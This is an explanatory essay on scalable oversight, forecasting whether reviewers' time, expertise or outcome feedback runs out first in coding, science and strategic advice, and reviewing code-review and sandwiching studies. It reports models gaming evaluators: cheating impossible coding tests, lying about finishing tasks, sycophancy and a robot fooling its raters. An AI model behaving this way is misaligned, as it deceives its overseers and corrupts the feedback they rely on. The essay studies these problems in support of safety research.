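# Which oversight research is urgent for coding, science and strategic advice

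## The limits of human evaluators and the forecast that pairs each with a kind of work

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems when they do work that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. That work might be a change to a large piece of software, a scientific result, or strategic advice to a company or government. The person evaluating it may lack the time, the knowledge, or a real-world result to compare it with. Different tools address different limits, so to have the right tools ready in time, researchers need some idea of which limit will become a problem first and in which kind of work.

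### What human verdicts are for

People judge AI work at two points, and the first is training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators choose the output they prefer from each pair. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the evaluators miss something, the reward model cannot learn it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) describes a robotic hand being trained to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to move between their viewpoint and the object, which looked the same on screen as moving towards the object.

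Even honest evaluators can train a model to prefer worse actions if they sometimes miss an action's merit. In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit and at 0 in the other 60%. The second kind averages 4 but loses most head-to-head comparisons, so training on preferences favours the first.

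The other point comes just before somebody relies on the work, as when a programmer reads a proposed change before adding it to a product. This check matters more if training has taught the system to look successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) speculatively describes a general tendency towards "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model aims to appear to have done well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) collects developers' figures for an extreme case, coding tasks that were impossible to complete. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. Cheating the tests is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given, without doing the intended task well.

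### Four things an evaluator can lack

**Time** is the most obvious limit. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so reviewers could roughly keep up. His example of reviewers falling behind is the software project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 pull requests (proposed changes that somebody should review before they go in). *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (Shlegeris, 2024) argues more generally that people would eventually understand any one action of an AI system if they investigated it long enough, but there are too many actions for that. A project therefore has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action. Reviewers can still reach too few verdicts, or reach them too late, leaving AI agents idle while they wait for approval.

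**Expertise** is the limit when more time would not enable an evaluator to judge the work. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), mentions judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, people with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of passages.

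**Feedback from outcomes** can be slow or dangerous to get. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) contrast a programmer, whose compiler rejects faulty code within milliseconds, with a venture capitalist, who gets feedback on an investment only years after making it. Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), calls some tasks "unsafe to verify". For example, nobody can responsibly test whether a powerful AI system is trustworthy by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching what it does.

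**Bias** can remain even when the evaluator has enough time, knowledge and facts. Models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that confidence can earn them better ratings. They can also pander to the evaluator's opinions (sycophancy). Careless errors tend to cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias during training.

These limits overlap. An expert usually reads faster than a novice, so expertise saves time. Shlegeris concedes that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would cost more than the whole project, and a check that expensive is in practice impossible. A rough way to tell the limits apart is to ask what would correct the verdict. If the same person would get it right with another week, the limit was time. If only a specialist would get it right, the limit was expertise. If the specialist would also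 have to wait to see what happened, the limit was the lack of an outcome. If the evaluator had everything needed and still preferred the worse answer, the limit was bias.

The *binding limit* is the one that currently lowers the quality or quantity of evaluation the most, so relaxing another would help little. Even if a venture fund doubles the hours its partners spend on each decision, they will still wait years to learn which decisions were right.

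Catalini and colleagues use similar language for the whole economy, where they expect the "binding constraint" on growth to be people's capacity to verify what AI systems do. Their formula for the cost of verifying a task is worth a look, because it shows what the idea of a binding limit assumes:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The cost of a verdict depends on the verifier's wage, the verifier's experience, and the delay before the truth about the work comes out. The whole delay counts, even if the checking takes minutes, because somebody is answerable for the result throughout. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned evaluator can anticipate how things will turn out, but it also raises the wage. If a verifier with twice the experience charges three times as much, each verdict costs one and a half times as much. A task counts as verifiable only when a verdict costs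 less than it is worth to whoever pays for it.

No factor in the formula is strictly binding. At a fixed wage, halving the delay cuts the cost by exactly as much as doubling the experience. Calling a limit binding is a stronger claim, because it means that in some kinds of work one shortage dominates and improving the other factors cannot make up for it. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence in each domain.

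### Two orderings

Two questions about what comes first are easily confused. The first is which limit reviewers in a given domain reach first, such as whether people who review AI-written code run out of time before the code becomes too hard for them to understand. The second is in which domain oversight fails first, such as whether it fails in coding before it fails in science.

Knowing which limit evaluators reach first in each kind of work does not settle which kind of work reaches its limit first. Time could be the first limit in coding and expertise the first in science, and science could still reach its limit years earlier. Strategic advice is a clear example, since its evaluators lacked timely outcomes long before AI. Jan Leike, who has led work on this problem at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, used economic policy as an example in a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, and doubted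 that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

Catalini and colleagues make the cross-domain claim that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because people could check them in seconds. They say problems spread from there as AI systems take on longer tasks with higher stakes. Their account is relevant to when a shortage will cause harm, but it does not identify what is in short supply.

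### The forecast

The forecast predicts which limit human evaluators will meet first in coding, in science and in strategic advice, and bases a research priority on each prediction.

| Domain | Limit that comes first | Reason | Research it makes urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Time | Reviewers can understand most changes, but AI systems write them faster than people can read them | Review and critique tools |
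| Science | Expertise | A result can rest on knowledge or reasoning that the available reviewers do not have | Expert help and debate |
| Strategic advice | Feedback from outcomes | Consequences take months or years to appear, and nobody sees how the rejected option would have gone | Outcome prediction and process supervision |

The table has no row for bias. Bias can distort verdicts in coding, science and strategic advice, but in the forecast it is not the first limit in any of them.

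Each type of research has a simple core:

- Review and critique tools are AI systems that read a piece of work and write out its flaws for whoever must judge it.
- Expert help gives an evaluator who is not a specialist the assistance of a person or a model that knows the field.
- Debate has AI systems argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do.
- Outcome prediction trains or tests a model on forecasts that later events prove right or wrong.
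- Process supervision rewards the steps by which a model works, as an overseer judges them, and not the final result.

Oversight tools for coding are the furthest into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that by November 2025 a model was reviewing every internal pull request at OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. That figure measures whether developers liked the comments, not how many errors went undetected. The paper also warned that developers might rely on the tool too much.

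No single author appears to state the three pairings together. The forecast combines claims that different people made for different purposes. Ronacher, Shlegeris and Trębacz together supply the coding pairing. The science pairing draws on a broader worry about work too complex for its evaluators. That worry is not confined to science, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) illustrates it with book summaries, complex code and weather prediction. For strategic advice, the closest source is the venture capital example. Catalini and colleagues come closest to the whole forecast because their model includes delay, experience and human time, but they combine these into a single cost and do not assign one to each domain. The pairings, and the step from them to a research agenda, therefore need support beyond agreement with any one of these authors.

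### How the problem changed its meaning

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "scalable oversight" itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used it for the problem that thorough evaluation takes too much time. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the trainers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on those.

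Their main suggestion was to let the robot see its true reward on only a small share of its attempts, and to have it learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward and when to trust them. A simple first experiment would show the reward on a random 10% of attempts and see whether the system learned nearly as well. This assumes that the user could judge the office if given an afternoon, so in the terms used here, the 2016 problem was a shortage of time.

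Six years later, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Leike made the same point with a graph in a 2023 talk. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. More evaluators, or more patient ones, would not close that gap. The survey *AI Alignment* attributes the oversight problem to both the expense of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what has to be evaluated.

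Both meanings are still in use, sometimes within a few lines of each other. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) defines scalable oversight as scaling up human oversight until it can cover systems smarter than people, then adds that models at the time had not yet posed that problem. Their transcripts could get long enough that help from another model was useful, but only because the models were "doing a lot of stuff". Shlegeris had argued a year earlier that handling this simpler situation is the central use of oversight techniques. Two researchers can therefore agree that scalable oversight is urgent but have different shortages in mind.

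### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Tasks also range from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction that cuts across the categories in the table. Leike described it in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, and Bowkis and colleagues build on it. At the crisp end, success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. At the fuzzy end, such as deciding what a research paper implies, the criteria are unclear and competent experts may disagree.

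A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. People can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for the troublesome ones, where human judgement is also systematically wrong. Other writers are less careful about the difference, and in *Benchmarking real work* (2026) "fuzzy" means roughly "hard to grade".

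Coding, science and strategic advice each include both crisp and fuzzy questions. Whether code passes its tests is crisp, but whether a project's maintainers would want to merge it is fuzzy, and *Benchmarking real work* proposes asking them. Science includes both proofs and arguments over what a result means. Some strategic questions are crisp but slow to resolve, such as whether a product will reach a given level of sales in three years. Training models on later events can help when the answer arrives late, but not when there is no criterion for judging it.

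For now, developers can often get verdicts on fuzzy questions by paying people for them. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike expected this to stop working eventually, and progress on a replacement has been slow. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reported little headway on hard fuzzy tasks, although the team had focused its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers did not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve.

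### Four views of the forecast

Researchers hold roughly four views on which limit matters and what to do about it. Some think reviewers will run out of time first, in coding and well beyond it. Others expect reviewers' knowledge to fall short first. A third group considers the lack of feedback from outcomes the most important limit. A fourth argues that the order in which the limits arrive shouldn't set research priorities.

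## The view that reviewers' time runs out first

The argument that reviewers' time runs out first starts from the claim that people can still judge models by reading what they did. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made this point about the models of November 2025 in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Faults are easier to fix when a reviewer can recognise misbehaviour in a transcript, because developers can rely on that judgement to change the training and then read new transcripts to see whether the fault has gone.

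The problem is how much reviewers have to read. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold over the first half of 2026. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI text in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that text is presumably intermediate working that nobody needs to read, but researchers have no more hours in the day to read the rest.

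A company can start running a hundred more copies of a model within hours, but reviewers' knowledge only falls short when somebody builds a model that does things they can't follow. So the volume of work can outgrow the hours available even if the work gets no harder. This is probably the best argument for expecting reviewers to run short of time before they run short of knowledge.

Hubinger accepts the premise but draws a different conclusion about research. In the post, he treats models that people can still review as the easy version of the problem, and he expects oversight based on behaviour to get harder as models improve. He asks for methods that keep working when people can no longer tell whether a model went wrong.

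### A queue inside companies

In software, a shortage of review time should show up as a queue of pull requests. Programmers on a shared project work on branches, which are separate lines of development. When a programmer finishes a task, they submit a pull request. Colleagues then read the changes, ask for corrections and merge the changes into the main version.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for such a queue in records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The firms adopted AI agents at different times, which let them compare adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all. The comparison is fair only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because much of the timing depended on steps such as legal approval and security checks, which have little to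 do with how fast a firm is growing.

Their estimates have moved as the data grew. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms up to March, they found 23% more pull requests after firms adopted agents. They found no significant rise in resolved issues, which are tasks on a team's list whose code has gone into use. The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main results:

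- Pull requests rose by 35.7%.
- The time from submitting a pull request to getting approval rose by 56.1%.
- Resolved issues rose by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline.
- Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in resolved issues, so the newer data suggest that more of the gain now reaches finished work. Resolved issues have still risen much less than pull requests.

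Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself then took 58.5% longer. The longer wait looks like a shortage of reviewers' time. The longer review could mean that the code had become harder to judge, or that reviewers kept leaving one request to deal with another. Chen and Stratton also estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4%, while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Since the number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per request rose by only about 6%, which would fit interruptions better than harder code. But this is a rough calculation from separate estimates, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton had also found in August that a larger share of changes needed revision, so some of the extra load comes from worse code, not only from more code.

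An earlier study found a similar queue but more bugs. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their reviews took 91% longer and they had 9% more bugs. Their average pull request was also 154% larger, and a larger change takes longer to read even if every line is simple.

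Woodruff had expected overloaded reviewers to start approving changes without really reading them, but conceded after the November results that the typical firm in the data had not done this. Woodruff still cautioned that firms that pay to track their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious outages.

Some reviews in open-source projects have become faster. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed pull requests from Codex about ten times as quickly as those from people, which raises doubts about how closely people read them. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after their projects began using agents. The developers' reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened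 in projects without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends.

These results show that review times alone are weak evidence for the time view. An overloaded reviewer can let the queue grow or read less carefully, so slow and fast reviews both fit the theory. Studies also need to measure the errors that reviewers missed, and Chen and Stratton's bug reports provide a rough first measure.

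### Why so much more code yields so little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the gain from AI carries through from writing code to shipping it. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and review each other's changes. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because a current developer who appears not to use AI might be using it privately.

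The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents work while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and then submit a pull request.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times the earlier level |
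| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not reported | 1.3 times |

Much of the shrinkage happens before a colleague reviews anything. Lines of code rose far more than files did, and Demirer and colleagues consider whether agents write wordier code. Review matters more between pull requests and releases. The drop there is smaller than the last column suggests, because the release figure leaves out autonomous agents. Without them, pull requests rise to about 1.8 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times. Review can't account for all of that gap, since someone also has to decide what to ship and prepare the release.

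Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra effort. Above one, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of effort. They estimate 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for human effort.

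For one stage, their model implies:

output = [w × code^r + (1 − w) × effort^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1) ÷ s

Output, code and effort are multiples of their earlier levels, w is the weight of code, and s is the elasticity. When s = 0.25, r = −3.

For example, if code and effort have equal weight (w = 0.5) and AI produces eight times as much code while human effort stays the same, output is [0.5 × 8^−3 + 0.5 × 1^−3]^(−1/3), or about 1.26, a rise of 26%. If human effort doubles as well, output is [0.5 × 8^−3 + 0.5 × 2^−3]^(−1/3), or about 2.51, a rise of roughly 150%.

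Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26% in this example, so eight times as much code already achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Doubling human effort without any extra code would raise output by about 21%. With eight times as much code, human effort becomes the binding limit, and doubling it nearly doubles output. Unlike in Catalini and colleagues' cost formula, the value of extra effort here depends on how much code there is.

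The 26% depends heavily on the equal weights. If code had 90% of the weight, the ceiling would be about 115%. The elasticity also comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it doesn't independently confirm why they shrank. "Effort" in the model includes design and coordination as well as review, so an elasticity of 0.25 is evidence that people are the bottleneck, but not that reviewers in particular are.

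### Making each hour of review go further

The model also gives a reason to prioritize research on tools that speed up review. Where an agent does the work and a person checks it, Demirer and colleagues set the effective effort to whichever is smaller, the amount of work the agent produces or the amount reviewers can clear, which is their hours multiplied by the amount they clear per hour. Once agents produce more than reviewers can clear, only review capacity determines the effective effort. A tool that doubles the amount reviewers clear per hour then has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers, which in the example raises the gain from 26% to about 150%.

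Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, produces similar results for the years to 2031. Software output rises by 57.8% and levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding does. These projections shouldn't carry much weight as forecasts, but the gap between them shows how much output depends on review in the model.

If reviewers' time is the binding limit, the urgent research is whatever helps them check more work per hour. AI critique could direct reviewers to the likely flaws, and automated tests could settle routine questions before human review begins. Developers could also reduce the amount of work that reaches reviewers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* proposes constraining agents with specifications so that they write less code with fewer defects. The same priority would apply to any work that AI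 produces faster than people can read, including mathematics papers.

Installing AI review tools has not removed the queue. Woodruff reports that 79.1% of the firms in the November data had adopted them and that people still did most of the reviewing. Whether such tools save time without letting errors through is a separate question. Woodruff also worries about how managers will respond to the simulation. They could speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or by having one model approve another's work and setting targets for merging quickly. Either response would shorten the time to approval, so research on review tools needs to count missed errors as well as hours saved.

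The shortage may also ease without much help from safety researchers. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, the researchers expect better AI to relieve the human bottlenecks. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* mentions that AI tools could do this by writing code that needs less review or by taking over more of the later stages. With the second approach, humans would make fewer decisions, which would solve the productivity problem but not necessarily the oversight problem.

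### Whose time is scarce

People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in the November data, and this is the figure that least fits the time view. If reviewing well requires knowing the code, a firm can't clear its queue just by hiring competent programmers with spare time, because they would first have to learn how the system works. The firm would be short of time from the few people who understand each part of the system, which is partly a shortage of knowledge.

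By the previous section's test, the limit depends on the reviewer. The engineer who knows the code would reach the right verdict with another week, so the limit is time, but for a colleague who doesn't know it, the limit is knowledge.

A careful reader might not put too much weight on the 82.8%, since teams usually send changes to whoever worked on that code last. That habit alone could produce a high share, even if engineers new to the code would review it just as well. A firm could test this by assigning some pull requests to engineers from other teams and comparing the faults they miss with those the usual reviewers miss. Without an experiment like that, nobody knows how much of the queue would clear if other people spent more hours reviewing.

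Code review can also be limited by how few people know the codebase. A good programmer can learn an unfamiliar one in weeks or months, and can often ask the person who wrote it. This shortage is milder than the one people fear in science, where none of the available reviewers may be able to follow a result, but it still affects which review tools look most useful. A tool that helps the usual reviewer read faster is best if only time is short, but if familiarity is short, a tool that explains the system to other engineers could do more, because more people could then review the code.

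These data would probably also favour the time view even if it were wrong. Jellyfish records how long pull requests wait when reviewers are short of time, but a reviewer who doesn't understand a change may approve it in minutes, leaving no long wait to record. If the fault is subtle enough, nobody files a bug report either.

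## The view that reviewers' knowledge runs out first

A reviewer who approves a change without understanding it might do no better with another week. Slower reading helps a reviewer catch a bad step in an argument only if they can tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. This is the main argument that knowledge runs out first, and it applies most clearly to science, where understanding a result can take years of training.

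This is why Leike expected developers to lose the option of paying people for verdicts. Developers can pay for more reviewing time and, for now, more talented reviewers, but at some point nobody will have the necessary knowledge.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a giant team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, trying to evaluate a new piece of string theory. Carlsmith doubts that they could do it, even if somebody split the work into many small questions and AI systems debated the relevant points in front of them. Human string theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced string theory more advanced than any human's. This is only an intuition, and Carlsmith calls it an open question how far such techniques go.

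Leike doesn't think AI safety research has reached the point where reviewers' knowledge runs out. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produce. He expected that they could also follow the work of a model as capable as a human AI researcher, because the work is in their own field. But reviewers working outside their own field may reach the limit much sooner.

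### How narrow an expert is

Scientific fields are so specialized that a qualified reviewer can be hard to find even among scientists. *SFBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge whether scientific claims are feasible, reports this problem with claims written by experts. The experts tended to write about their own narrow topics, so another expert from the same sub-field often knew too little to judge the claims confidently. For example, a materials scientist who works on superconductors is unlikely to be reliable on alloys.

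*SFBench* responded by asking for claims that a colleague could reasonably assess. That was sensible for a benchmark, but it presumably filtered out some of the claims hardest to find a reviewer for. It also noted that experts are often very accurate within a narrow topic and only moderately accurate outside it, whereas AI systems could stay fairly competent across many topics. A model could therefore combine results from several specialties in a way that no single specialist can check, even if it is no better than the specialists at any one of them.

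### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to study in advance the problem of work that no expert can judge. Cotra's example was GPT-3, a language model that had picked up far more information about illness than the people on Reddit whom a sick person might otherwise ask. By default, though, it imitated a random internet user instead of giving its best advice. Cotra asked how people who knew less about medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had.

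In *sandwiching*, the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people, so the more expert group can check how well the less expert group did. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task, such as answering physics questions, that the model could do better than the non-experts but not better than the experts.
2. The non-experts try to make the model do the task reliably. They may use any tools, including the model, but no help from the experts, not even written material.
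3. Once the non-experts are convinced that they have succeeded, the experts score the result against what careful expert supervision would have achieved.
4. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment.

The aim is a method reliable enough to work on the first attempt, without experts to catch mistakes. Cotra suggested training models to explain technical terms or summarise relevant papers, and dividing problems among many people.

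*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported the first test of the idea. Bowman and colleagues simplified it by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. Another five answered 100 questions from the QuALITY benchmark about short stories of some 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each question. The model was a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

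| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning aloud | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert humans (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

So people who chatted with an unreliable model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. But the experiment was small, and its design favored the method. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had done too well unaided to count as a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which let them learn which tactics worked. Real overseers would not get this feedback. Even with these advantages, pooled answers to exam questions that carried the highest possible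 confidence were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not conclude that chatting would be enough to oversee more capable systems.

Only the exam questions tested a shortage of knowledge. The story questions were hard because participants had five minutes for a text that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without the limit, they would probably have got most of them right, so by the test in the first section they were short of time. Later work also mixes the two shortages. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users guide a model as it writes software requirements, and an expert scores how well the result matches what the users wanted. The users may lack software expertise or just the mental capacity to check everything, so we couldn't tell from a good score which shortage the method had eased.

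### Why the advantage may not have come from checking

The result on the exam questions has a less encouraging explanation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that participants who got an exam question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. A second dataset showed the same pattern. This is consistent with participants answering a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model told them.

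A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people either know an answer or guess at random, and the model does equally well on the questions they know and the ones they don't. Then:

accuracy = share known + (1 − share known) × model's accuracy

With four options, someone who scores 57.2% unaided knows roughly 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If that person accepts the model's answers to the other 57%, the formula gives 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%. So nearly all of their advantage could have arisen without anyone successfully checking what the model told them.

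The same calculation for the story questions gives about 72%, and participants scored 76.8%. Unlike the exam group, they could check the model's answers by asking it for a quotation and searching for it in the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between longer conversations and wrong answers there either. With four people per task, these results are only suggestive, but they are what we would expect if a model's help makes up for missing time more easily than for missing knowledge.

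### When people know little that the model doesn't

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on topics that most participants knew little about, including Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three quarters of them. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

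| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 192 | 106 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Subjects | Contract law, evidence law, medicine, Lojban grammar | Contract law, evidence law, surgery, Lojban translation |
| Form of help | Conversation with GPT-3.5 | A written answer from GPT-4 and about 20 minutes of web research |
| Extra help for half the participants | Arguments for both answers | A list of points to research |
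| Accuracy with the extra help | 73% | 73% |
| Accuracy without it | 69% | 74% |
| Model's accuracy | 75% | 75% |

In the first study, participants' average score rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but they would have done better by accepting the model's original answer every time. The researchers had even taught them tactics that Bowman's participants found useful, such as asking about each option separately. Seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matters for debate, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

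The calculation above helps explain why the earlier advantage disappeared. With two options, people who score 55% unaided know only about 10% of the answers. If they had relied on their own knowledge for those and deferred to the model on the rest, they would have scored about 77.5%, hardly more than the model's 75%. Bowman's participants had much more knowledge to add. Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as models learn more of what people know. That is reasonable, but the studies don't test it directly, because the researchers fixed the model's accuracy by choosing which questions to use.

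The second study gave participants better conditions, including web access and pay of $17.50 per question, but they did no better than the model. The list of research points didn't help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of the points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole failure. Bias is never the first limit in the forecast, but here it may have kept people from using their research well.

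Results from a small extra group slightly support that reading. Ten people answered the questions using only web research, without seeing any AI answer, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Those participants could perhaps have found many of the answers too, but ten people are too few to show whether seeing GPT-4's answer lowered their scores.

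The studies are weaker evidence that more time wouldn't help. Some participants in the second study could take longer than 20 minutes and earned $15 extra for each right answer, but few used the extra time, and nobody spent a week learning contract law. Recchia and colleagues show only that a short conversation or some quick research didn't enable non-experts to tell when the model was wrong.

### When no expert can score the experiment

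Sandwiching works only while someone better informed can check the results. Once a model surpasses every expert in a field, researchers can still run the first two steps, but nobody can tell whether the non-experts succeeded. The researchers then lack *ground truth*, a correct answer known independently of the evaluator's opinion. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers this lack the main reason overseeing smarter systems is hard.

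Leike proposes testing whether an overseer prefers a piece of work to a deliberately damaged copy, for example one with an error added to an argument. Researchers can run this test without knowing whether the original is right, because the damaged copy is almost certainly worse. In a tougher version, they train a model to insert flaws that are as subtle and as serious as possible.

Such tests can show that an oversight method misses errors of a known kind, and they let researchers compare two methods, but they can't show that the original is correct. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. Even a method that catches every planted flaw could miss a mistaken assumption that everyone in the field shares.

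Researchers could also check how an oversight method performs as the gap in knowledge grows. Cotra argues that if the same tools let several groups of non-experts match people who knew more, across many subjects and levels of ability, there would be no particular reason to expect the tools to fail once a model became slightly better than the best experts. Such results would be decent evidence that the tools work slightly beyond human ability, but much weaker evidence that they work far beyond it.

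Another substitute uses a small model in the role of the human. Leike described experiments at OpenAI in which a small model labelled training data for a larger one, while the researchers kept the true answers for scoring. The larger model learned to outperform its teacher on a range of language tasks, but barely did so at predicting people's preferences, which is what reward models do. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human judgements won't keep working once models are more capable than the people judging them. He also called this reasoning by analogy, because people differ from small models.

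### Extending the experts or equipping everyone else

Two kinds of research follow from a shortage of knowledge, and which is more urgent depends on whether anybody can still judge the work.

If only a few people can judge the work, their judgement has to be applied to more of it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recommends encoding how experts reason so that automated evaluation can use it, because non-specialists can't reliably tell whether, for example, health advice is clinically appropriate. Asking a second model isn't enough, since two models can agree with each other and both disagree with an expert. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that automated judges of AI-generated hypotheses could not yet replace experts, and warned that relying on them could make assessments systematically too optimistic. The scientists also had systematic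 biases, which an automated judge would reproduce if it copied their judgements.

AI critique can also save experts some of the work of finding problems. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that people and AI systems had made of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. The study found that 26% of the issues were raised only by AI reviewers, but it concluded that AI reviewers complement human reviewers and can't replace them. Someone who knows the field well still has to decide which criticisms are right.

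If tools help experts review more work, the main limit becomes the time of the few people who have the knowledge. Code review is similar, since most reviews go to people who already know the code. Tools for experts are therefore the natural priority for most science today, and they overlap heavily with the review tools we would need if reviewers' time ran out first.

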